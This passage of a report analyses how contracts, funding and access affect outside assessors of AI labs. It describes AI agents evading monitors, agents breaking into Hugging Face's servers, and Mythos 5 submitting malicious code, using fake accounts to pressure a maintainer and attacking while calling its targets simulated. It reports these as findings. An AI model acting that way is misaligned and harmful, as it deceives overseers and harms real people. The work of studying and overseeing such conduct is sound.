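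Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, its head of frontier assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

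The point about standards is true, and Anthropic had said much the same in September, but it doesn't explain the gap. Altman had promised access like an employee's, and OpenAI can tell without an industry standard whether its employees can use tools such as Slack. A lab may well have good reasons to start small, including security and its customers' privacy. But if it promises more access as the relationship deepens, an assessor's first critical report puts all the later access at risk.

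### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors who can talk to a lab's staff still need those staff to feel safe talking. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired the safety researchers Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR while it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of that investigation.

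OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, and has not publicly described the conduct or information involved.

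The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that he was fired "because of the way I communicated with METR." He also said that talking to METR had been his job. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, and the three wrote that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

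Wang's case seems to have had less to do with assessors. OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Wang said she had been given that access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported within minutes.

A later report may help OpenAI's case. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 22 October that some of the three dismissed researchers had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with an outside safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel, but the Journal reported that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Disappearing messages make it harder for a company to establish what its staff disclosed, though they don't show that anyone disclosed something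 improper.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but the dismissals could make other employees more cautious even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. Its staff know that METR's main technical contact lost his job and says his dealings with METR were the reason. Without a detailed public explanation, they have to guess which conversations are safe. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak. This is plausible, though Korbak's group is hardly neutral. The group asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organizations. With clear rules, employees would know what is allowed, and OpenAI could prove real violations more easily.

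The letter also expressed fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR and chose it for the November pilots. The fear about access seems more accurate, at least judged against Altman's promise.

### Evidence from stock analysts

Nobody has measured whether labs reward lenient assessors with better access. Researchers have studied a similar question about stock analysts, who publish profit forecasts and buy or sell recommendations. They usually work for brokerage firms. The companies they cover don't employ them, but before 2000 a company's managers could privately give useful information to analysts they liked.

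Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, looked for signs of this favoritism in the accuracy of analysts' forecasts. They could not observe private conversations, but better information should produce better forecasts, so they compared each analyst's accuracy with that of other analysts covering the same company, before and after the analyst issued a recommendation. If two analysts had been equally accurate and the one with the more favorable recommendation then became more accurate than the other, that would suggest that management was helping that analyst. On average, analysts with more favorable recommendations did improve more than those with less favorable ones.

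The pattern appeared before but not after Regulation FD (Fair Disclosure), a US rule that took effect in October 2000 and barred companies from giving important private information to selected analysts and investors. The timing strengthens the case that access caused the earlier improvement, but it isn't conclusive because the stock market crash and new rules for analysts changed the profession in the same years.

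In *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management and Survival*, Ke and Yu (2006) studied a subtler way to please managers in the years before the rule. Some analysts began with an optimistic profit forecast, then cut it until it was slightly too low just before the results came out. This gave the company a hopeful outlook early on and let it announce later that it had beaten expectations. Analysts who followed this pattern made more accurate forecasts overall and were less likely to lose their jobs. Both effects were stronger where executives were selling many of their own shares, and so had more to gain from a friendly forecast, and where profits were hard to predict, so analysts had more need of help.

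Ke and Yu's results held whether or not the analyst's employer had an investment banking business. Banks hoping to win a company's business had an obvious financial reason to flatter it. The results matter for AI because they suggest that access could be a motive without that money. They also show why a good track record is weak proof of independence, since the analysts who bent their forecasts to please managers were more accurate than their rivals.

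An AI assessor depends more on access than a stock analyst did. An analyst without a friend in management could still work from public accounts, but an assessor can't test an unreleased model unless the lab invites them. On the other hand, a lab has only a few skilled assessors to choose from, while a large company had many analysts. The analyst studies could also compare each forecast with a profit figure published soon afterwards, but there is no equivalent figure for how dangerous a model really was.

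Regulation FD worked by making companies share with the public whatever they shared with anyone. Labs can't fully do the same, because publishing raw reasoning records or security details could help competitors and criminals. But they could offer the same access to every qualified assessor, which would make it harder to reward a lenient one.

### Future jobs at the lab

The last item in the table, a future job, affects individual assessors more than the organizations that employ them. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who left a rating agency to work for a company they had been rating. It compared each analyst's rating of that company with another agency's and tracked how the gap changed as the move approached. An improvement in the company's finances should have raised both ratings, so if only the departing analyst's rating rose,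 the new job was a more likely explanation.

The analysts inflated their ratings of future employers before they moved, but not their ratings of other companies, so the pattern doesn't look like general leniency. The departing analysts' ratings also became less informative when compared with market measures of the companies' credit quality. This suggests that the inflation didn't come only from companies hiring analysts who sincerely thought well of them.

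People also move between assessors and labs. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before joining OpenAI, and Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. Nothing suggests that either went easy on OpenAI before the move, and both argued after it for giving outside assessors more access.

The rating study is still relevant because it found bias toward a particular future employer, which a ban on corporate funding would not remove. Embedded assessment may strengthen the motive to please a future employer, because assessors work every day with people who could become their managers. The effect on a report could be smaller than in credit ratings, because several people usually write an AI assessment and may correct one colleague's leniency. It could also be larger if several of them hope to work at the same lab. Rules on cooling-off periods and job discussions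 address this motive directly.

### Whether a lab can afford to drop a critic

Assessors' fear of losing access might be exaggerated, because labs need assessors if they want people to believe their safety claims. A lab that visibly dropped a respected critic would give reporters a story and invite regulators to ask what the critic had found.

METR's record supports this. Four months after its complaint about o3, it assessed GPT-5 in partnership with OpenAI, and it has worked on other OpenAI models since. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system during a three-week test. METR published its detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August. OpenAI still reached a preliminary agreement with METR in November for another test of its monitoring.

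METR has disagreed with Anthropic as well. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, contrary to Anthropic's judgment. METR reached this view after seeing a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data, and its public disagreement would have been hard to support without that access.

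METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers move faster.

These cases count against the idea that one critical report ends a relationship. They are weaker evidence about assessors in general, because METR is probably the assessor a lab would find hardest to drop. It has its own donors, a strong reputation and reporters who follow its work. A small team on its first project has none of these, and few people would notice if a lab didn't work with it again. METR's good standing may also be partly due to the restraint it described in the *Frontier Risk Report*.

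A lab can also restrict a critic's access instead of dropping them. It can allow two weeks of testing instead of four, approve fewer employees for interviews, or leave the most sensitive system out of scope. The lab can give a respectable reason for each restriction, and each attracts less attention than dropping the critic would. Because a lab needs credible assessors, it has reason to keep a well-known critic, but much less reason to give that critic generous access.

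## How contracts decide what gets reported

A lab's agreement with an assessor sets who does the testing, what they may test, how long they have and what they may publish. The lab can use any of these terms to soften a finding without anyone writing anything false. Suppose a lab hires an assessor to test whether its monitoring system would catch an AI agent that tried to copy secret files out of the company.

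### Before the tests begin

A lab may talk to several assessors before it chooses one. One assessor might record a failure whenever an AI agent gets past its monitor, while another might record one only if files actually leave the company's network. Both definitions are defensible, but the lab can expect a milder report from the assessor with the narrower one. The lab could also shop for a favorable result by hiring both and publishing only the milder report. If the contract required the lab to name every assessor it hired for a given model, readers would know that a report was missing, but they still wouldn't know which assessors the lab had approached and not hired.

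Generous publication terms mean little if the assessor is anonymous. Zhipu AI, a Chinese lab, told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that assessors could in some cases publish without its approval, and that it had committed to reproducing an independent report, unredacted, in its model documentation. But it preferred not to name the assessors, so readers can't find out whether anyone used these rights.

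A lab may also choose the individual testers. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who will work on its premises, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are sensible, but a lab could also use them to keep out a stubborn researcher. That would be harder if the lab had to give written reasons for each refusal and the assessor had the right to publish the number of refusals.

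The lab and the assessor agree on what the assessment will cover. A lab might include its coding agents but leave out its research agents, even if those can open far more files. The contract could require the report to list anything the assessor asked to test and the lab refused. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI has a version of this term. Transluce can ask for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI granted or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

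Even a test of the right model can come too late to find the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and monitors around a model as on the model itself. Apollo had something to gain from this argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded assessor. But it is right that a contract covering only the finished model leaves out whatever happened during training or internal use.

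Apollo's dispute with OpenAI over its pilot shows how loose wording can cause trouble. OpenAI had offered Apollo "selected" models, training checkpoints and records. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, then complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training." According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a mischaracterization of the initial access OpenAI had planned and said he was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking.

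Both could be partly right. "Selected" could mean one checkpoint or fifty, and OpenAI may have intended to start small and add more. But Apollo had publicly announced that it would examine four broad claims about OpenAI's models, and Von Arx's group, Nightingale, judged the access too limited to assess them. An appendix listing each model and set of records, signed before the announcement, would have left much less to dispute.

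Dividing the work among specialists can also leave gaps. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles that OpenAI published in September, which call for independent assessment of safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. OpenAI expects several assessors to take different parts according to their expertise. Unless one of their contracts includes the job, there may be no team responsible for checking whether the parts together support the company's argument.

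The last thing to settle before testing is how much testing the assessor can do. Suppose the agent in the example gets past the monitor once in every 100 attempts. An assessor with time for 20 attempts has an 18% chance of seeing this happen at least once, while one with time for 300 has a 95% chance. After 20 attempts with no failures, the assessor could truthfully report that the monitor caught every one, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%.

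OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that before the release covered by the survey, the longest continuous access it gave an outside assessor was more than two weeks and at most three. It also limited assessors' queries, though the limits were higher than for ordinary customers. A useful contract would guarantee a minimum number of days and queries, counted from the day the assessor receives the version the lab intends to release. If the lab changed the model substantially, the count would restart.

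### Turning results into a report

Suppose the assessor gets its 300 attempts and the agent beats the monitor in 12 of them. The report could include the share of attempts the monitor caught, which is 96%. It could also include the chance that an agent making 25 attempts would get past the monitor at least once, which is 64% if each attempt is independent. Only the second figure would worry a reader, though both come from the same result.

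The simplest protection is to agree in writing what counts as a failure before anyone sees the results, much as medical researchers register a trial's main outcome in advance. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes a similar proposal that the assessor try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. OpenAI's September principles also define a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test. Each claim should name the risks and conditions it covers, and its assumptions and limits.

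Because the lab writes the claims that the assessor tests, it can choose claims it expects to pass. A result of 96% would refute a claim that the lab's monitor catches 99% of attempts, but a lab that privately expected 96% could claim 95%. The assessor should therefore be able to propose its own claims, and to tell readers when a claim is too weak to be worth testing.

The lab can also influence the report by commenting on the draft. If the assessor found 12 failures in a monitor, the report could describe them in the opening paragraph or on page 40, after a discussion of how much the monitor has improved. Each of the lab's comments may be reasonable ("this wording could confuse readers"), but if they all favor the lab, the final report will be milder than the draft. A contract that gives the assessor editorial control lets it reject such comments. Publishing the comments beside the report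 would discourage the lab from making weak ones and show readers what the assessor changed in response.

An assessor may have full control of its own report but little control over the lab's system card summary, which is the version most people read. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the "final say" over the content of its system cards. It shares its summaries with assessors before publication and sometimes agrees on excerpts with them. Assessors would be better protected if they could publish the complete report on the same day as the system card and have the card link to it. Journalists would then have both versions while writing about the launch.

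### OpenAI's 2025 contract terms

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with the assessors that test its models before release. It deserves credit for this, since the contracts make their terms confidential. OpenAI describes the excerpts as illustrative, and their wording varies, so a given assessor may have agreed to only some of the terms.

In the contracts, the assessor is a "Supplier," the usual word for a business selling goods or services. The Supplier may use its findings for research, teaching and academic publication. In some cases it keeps this right, and in others OpenAI "licenses back" the right, which suggests OpenAI owns the findings. The use must be non-commercial, which could be a problem for a vendor whose reports also advertise its services. The Supplier must also submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval beforehand.

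This approval is especially powerful because the definition of confidential information covers the assessor's own work product as well as OpenAI's technology, finances and customers. In the example, the sentence "the monitor missed 12 of 300 attempts" would be confidential simply because the assessor had discovered it under the contract, even though it reveals nothing about how the monitor works.

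Some of an assessor's findings could remain confidential long after customers begin using the finished model. OpenAI's definition of a non-public model includes individual versions and snapshots that the company has not released by the proposed publication date. Assessors often test early checkpoints, or versions with the safeguards removed, that OpenAI never intends to release.

Under one excerpt, confidentiality expires after two years, except for trade secrets. Two years is a long time in this field. METR dates its assessment of GPT-4o to August 2024 and its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol to June 2026. The assessor may also disclose what the law or a court order requires, but it must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The listed exceptions do not include voluntarily warning a regulator, although whistleblower laws might protect an assessor who did so.

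OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. That purpose is narrow and reasonable, but the publication clause as written gives the company much wider power. It sets no grounds for refusing approval and no deadline for a decision, and it does not require OpenAI to give reasons. OpenAI could therefore block a report because it was embarrassing, or never reply. Other parts of the contracts may limit this power, but the excerpts OpenAI chose to publish include no such limits.

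There is no public evidence that OpenAI has abused its power to approve assessors' reports. The company points to published work that it had reviewed, including METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo's on o1 and a GPT-5 assessment by the security firm Irregular. These examples show that OpenAI has approved detailed reports, but not how often it refuses or what assessors left out to win approval. Even if OpenAI has never refused anyone, an assessor that needs written permission to publish has a reason to be cautious from the first draft.

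OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that assessors who test a model independently after its release may publish without approval. They can therefore repeat some of their earlier tests on the public version and report the results. This protects the reporting of simple capability tests, but it is much less useful if the finding depended on raw reasoning records or a version without safeguards. The results also come too late to affect the launch.

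### The pilots of 2026

The agreements for embedded assessments have better publication terms. In its pilots, OpenAI has the right to request redactions, so it has to identify what it wants removed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols for disputes, statements by employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Transluce published its own terms. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms and OpenAI's descriptions of its work with METR and Goodfire. Сизов quotes Anthropic's terms with METR, which date from October.

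| Term | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment | None; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Apollo usually charges market rates | None | Resembles contract work, according to Mowshowitz | None |
| Subject | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Four claims about whether models subvert oversight | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Monitoring and debugging of training | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
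| Publication | Transluce has editorial control, but can't publish results on internal-only models | Two public reports | Public findings after redaction | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto |
| Grounds for redaction | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Narrow categories set in advance |
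| Information from employees | Listed access covers models, tests and records | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | OpenAI's common protocol | OpenAI's common protocol | Staff may share information as they would with colleagues |
| If the two sides disagree | Appeal to executives and a board committee | Apollo may explain the limits publicly | OpenAI's common protocol | OpenAI's common protocol | METR may say whether a redaction was justified |

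Apollo's rule on redactions is the clearest improvement on the 2025 excerpts, because under it embarrassment alone doesn't justify a redaction. But the rule still leaves OpenAI considerable freedom. An unfavorable finding about an unreleased system will nearly always contain confidential information, so OpenAI could redact it on that ground even if the real motive was embarrassment. Apollo has also agreed that OpenAI may remove the evidence behind a conclusion, so readers might learn that Apollo was worried without learning why.

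Transluce's terms allow redaction of any non-public information, which could cover almost everything the team sees at OpenAI. The terms also ban publishing results about internal-only models, a stricter limit because those models may include a lab's most capable systems. If Transluce found that one of these models deceived its overseers, the public report could not include the result. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could demand changes, but customers and legislators would not know what had prompted them.

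The rule on employee conversations could be just as restrictive. In the example, an engineer might tell the assessor that the monitor had been switched off for a week. Under its terms, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it (an "attestation") or Apollo established it independently, for instance from system logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

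OpenAI has a fair reason to want this rule. An engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a casual remark shouldn't appear in a public report as established fact. Apollo's right to report a refusal also gives OpenAI some reason to confirm true statements, since readers will wonder what it wouldn't confirm. But the rule makes OpenAI the judge of evidence against itself when there are no records to check. Apollo could instead publish the claim as unconfirmed, with OpenAI's response next to it, as newspapers often do.

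Anthropic's October terms look stronger because it gave up any veto and limited redactions to categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, communications with lawyers and details of how its models are built. METR may criticize a redaction publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. It can therefore accuse Anthropic of hiding something without breaking the contract, and most companies would want to avoid that accusation.

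METR's assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, was done under such terms, though they may not have been the same ones. METR wrote that Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the post, which sounds much broader than a few narrow categories. METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports under earlier arrangements, so its description and Anthropic's may refer to different agreements. If they refer to the same one, the categories were wider in practice than Anthropic's examples suggested.

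METR was able to disclose that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence, and to say whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted. METR also said that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations.

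Outsiders can't check whether METR read the redacted evidence too leniently or too harshly. Redaction protects the lab's secrets, but it also shields the assessor's judgment from scrutiny and prevents outsiders from repeating any test that depends on the redacted material. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has said that assessors' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

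### Why labs want to review reports

Labs have good reasons to see a report before the public does. A description of how an AI agent evaded a monitor could help someone else do the same. Anthropic says that some of its safety information would be useful to malicious actors, and that other details, such as its computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. A company cannot reasonably be expected to give rivals its best ideas, and people who want AI development to slow down also have a reason to keep those ideas from spreading.

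A lab may also need time to repair a fault. OpenAI's September principles provide for this, and researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software often give the maker a fixed period before they publish. Review can also correct honest mistakes. An assessor new to a company's systems might mistake a test server for a live one, and an engineer who works on those systems could quickly catch the error.

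Perhaps the best argument for review rights is that a lab would probably show an assessor fewer secrets if it couldn't keep them out of the report. METR could not have examined Anthropic's internal evidence on research speed if Anthropic had expected all of it to appear online. A heavily redacted assessment that draws on such evidence may tell the public more than an unredacted assessment of only the finished model.

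These arguments justify less than the 2025 wording allows. A lab can protect a secret by removing it, without having to approve the whole publication. It can repair a fault during a delay with an end date. It can correct mistakes by commenting, and an assessor that ignores a valid correction will embarrass itself. None of these purposes requires the power to block a conclusion such as "the monitor is not reliable enough for this use."

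The hardest case is a conclusion that is itself a trade secret. If a model has doubled the speed of a lab's research, rivals would like to know, but so would the public and the government. No contract wording can both keep the conclusion from rivals and tell the public. The contract could at least require that a regulator or an independent board receive the conclusion when the public does not.

### Contract terms that would help

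The lab should pay before it receives the report, or an independent party should hold the fee until the work is done. Otherwise, even if the fee doesn't depend on the results, a lab that receives an unfavorable report could dispute the invoice or pay late, which matters to a small firm with salaries due. The contract should also specify which tests the assessor will perform and how many hours it will spend, so that an assessor who has already been paid can't do too little work.

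A lab should not be able to end an assessor's contract because of a finding. It would still need to be able to remove an assessor that leaked data or broke security rules, but a hostile lab could look for such a violation to use as a pretext. A good contract would therefore limit early termination to listed causes and let a neutral arbitrator decide disputes over them. It would also let the assessor publish what it had found before termination, so the lab would have less to gain from a pretext.

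If a contract gives the lab a fixed time to request redactions, such as 30 days, the assessor should be free to publish once the deadline passes without a request. Under the approval rule in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, the assessor can't publish without written permission, so the lab can block publication by not replying. Dangerous flaws may take longer than 30 days to fix, so the lab could ask for a single extension for the technical details, with the main conclusion still published on time.

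When the lab removes something, the assessor should be able to say how much was removed, what category it falls in, and whether the conclusion depends on it. All the redaction terms published for the pilots include some part of this right. Apollo Research calls its broader right to explain the conditions of its work "meta-transparency," and used it in December to complain about the scope of its pilot. Chen's irritated response suggests that public complaints put pressure on a lab. They can also damage the relationship, so an assessor that hopes for another contract may hesitate to use the right. If every report had to include a standard form, such as the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, disclosure would become routine and therefore less hostile.

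Someone outside the company's management should receive an unredacted copy of the report at the same time as management, so that executives can't keep a finding from the board or soften it in a summary. Transluce's terms provide for giving the Safety and Security Committee a complete copy but do not specify when. If the copy arrived only after weeks of negotiation with OpenAI's staff, the committee might get a gentler version, even with nothing redacted. The committee also belongs to OpenAI's own foundation, so it is less independent of the company than a regulator would be.

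Finally, the contract should name who settles disputes. Transluce starts with its contact at OpenAI and can then appeal to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. That is much better than having to settle disputes with the project manager, but everyone Transluce can appeal to is connected with OpenAI. An outside arbitrator with a security clearance and a week to decide could judge whether a passage was a trade secret without making it public.

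### Terms that reach the next contract

Most of these protections apply only to the current report. An assessor that has already been paid, has full editorial control and can contact the board directly may still fear that the lab will choose someone else next time. Transluce is in roughly this position, though it stands to lose access rather than money. It and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. The current six-week pilot began in early December, so Transluce may be writing its report while negotiating the terms of the next assessment.

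A longer contract would reduce this pressure. In the earlier example of an assessor that earned 60% of its revenue from one lab, softening a report was profitable unless the chance of discovery was above 45%. If the lab guaranteed the first three of the five years, only the profits from years four and five, with a present value of about $2.35 million, would be at risk at the start of the contract. With the same 30-point drop in the chance of renewal, candor would cost the assessor about $0.70 million on average instead of $2.05 million, so the break-even chance of discovery would fall to about 15%.

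The pressure would return toward the end of the third year, when the lab was deciding whether to renew. A single long, non-renewable term would avoid this, because the assessor would have no renewal to lose by being candid. But the lab would lose an experienced team at the end of each term, and the few other qualified assessors might already be working for its competitors. The assessor could also still hope to sell the lab something else, so the contract would need to bar other sales for a few years afterward.

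For an unpaid assessor, the equivalent is guaranteed access to the lab's next few models on the same terms. A lab would probably resist promising access to systems it hasn't built yet. It might more readily agree to explain publicly why it dropped an assessor, and to let the assessor reply. This would discourage the lab from dropping critics, though it could always say it wanted a fresh perspective.

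Stronger publication rights could increase the pressure on assessors at renewal. A lab that can edit a harsh report has less reason to worry about who writes it. If the contract takes away that power, the lab can influence the result only through its choice of assessor and the scope it offers, so it may choose both more carefully. A contract between the lab and the assessor can't easily prevent this, because the lab decides whom to invite before any contract exists.

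## What published AI assessments show so far

There is no public evidence that an outside assessor has changed an AI safety finding to please a lab, and nobody seems to have systematically compared paid and unpaid assessments. The direct evidence consists of individual reports, which show what assessors under different financial arrangements have been willing to publish and how the labs responded, but not whether or how much the assessors softened their findings.

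### METR's unpaid reviews of Anthropic

METR, which takes no money from labs, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. In the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. It also admitted that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

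METR (2026) was much more critical in May. Anthropic had argued, partly based on a survey about how people used its model Claude Opus 4.6, that the model carried very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR objected to the survey's size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

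Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR also reviewed the expected changes. METR published both reviews, as it had in March for two versions of a sabotage report (METR, 2026), and advised readers to use the original. Publishing both kept the original faults on record. The later review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. But it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold the non-public evidence on which the report relied heavily.

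Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) was also mixed. It examined Anthropic's claim that its July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what their developers intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, there will be less reason to believe the risk is low as the models become more capable.

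Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes in response to its comments but did not change any conclusion. However, examples that Anthropic left out of its public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned that these examples were unfavorable but did not learn what they were.

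### METR's assessment of research speed

METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was much more thorough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on computing power, staffing, AI use and test scores. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but did not pay it.

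Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

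The unwelcome part concerned what Anthropic had told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

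This is probably the closest the public record comes to a documented case of softening, but the lab did it in its own report and an unpaid assessor exposed it. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it was more reassuring than the private version would have been.

METR could not publish most of its best evidence. The Bot Mutiny article lists the redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so there was no finding to redact, and the public knows about the dropped check only because METR disclosed it.

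Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive. On 10 November, five days after the assessment appeared, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic moved closer to METR's view in the filing, but the timing alone doesn't prove that METR's report was the reason.

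### The UK institute's findings on misbehaving models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department, so it doesn't need fees from labs. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. The institute then reviewed 122 runs of one hacking challenge by several models and found ten in which an agent had acted against real people or organizations on the live internet. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), the breakdown AISI published a week later attributed 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

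In the worst case described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute found no resulting harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree. Järviniemi and colleagues advised assessors to count such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning suggests it thinks it is in a simulation. Their advice makes it harder for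 a lab to dismiss a bad result by saying the model knew it was only a test.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day and confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty." Newer Claude models did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and the company disagreed about why. The models may have had better training or recognized that someone was testing them.

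AISI is publicly funded, so it didn't have the usual conflict of interest, but it had a different one because it was investigating its own accident. It had deliberately turned on internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, which gave it a reason to blame the model rather than the test. Anthropic had the opposite incentive. AISI admitted that its design choices had partly enabled the behavior. It has since worked to improve its security and monitoring, and no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

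### Findings from Apollo and Irregular

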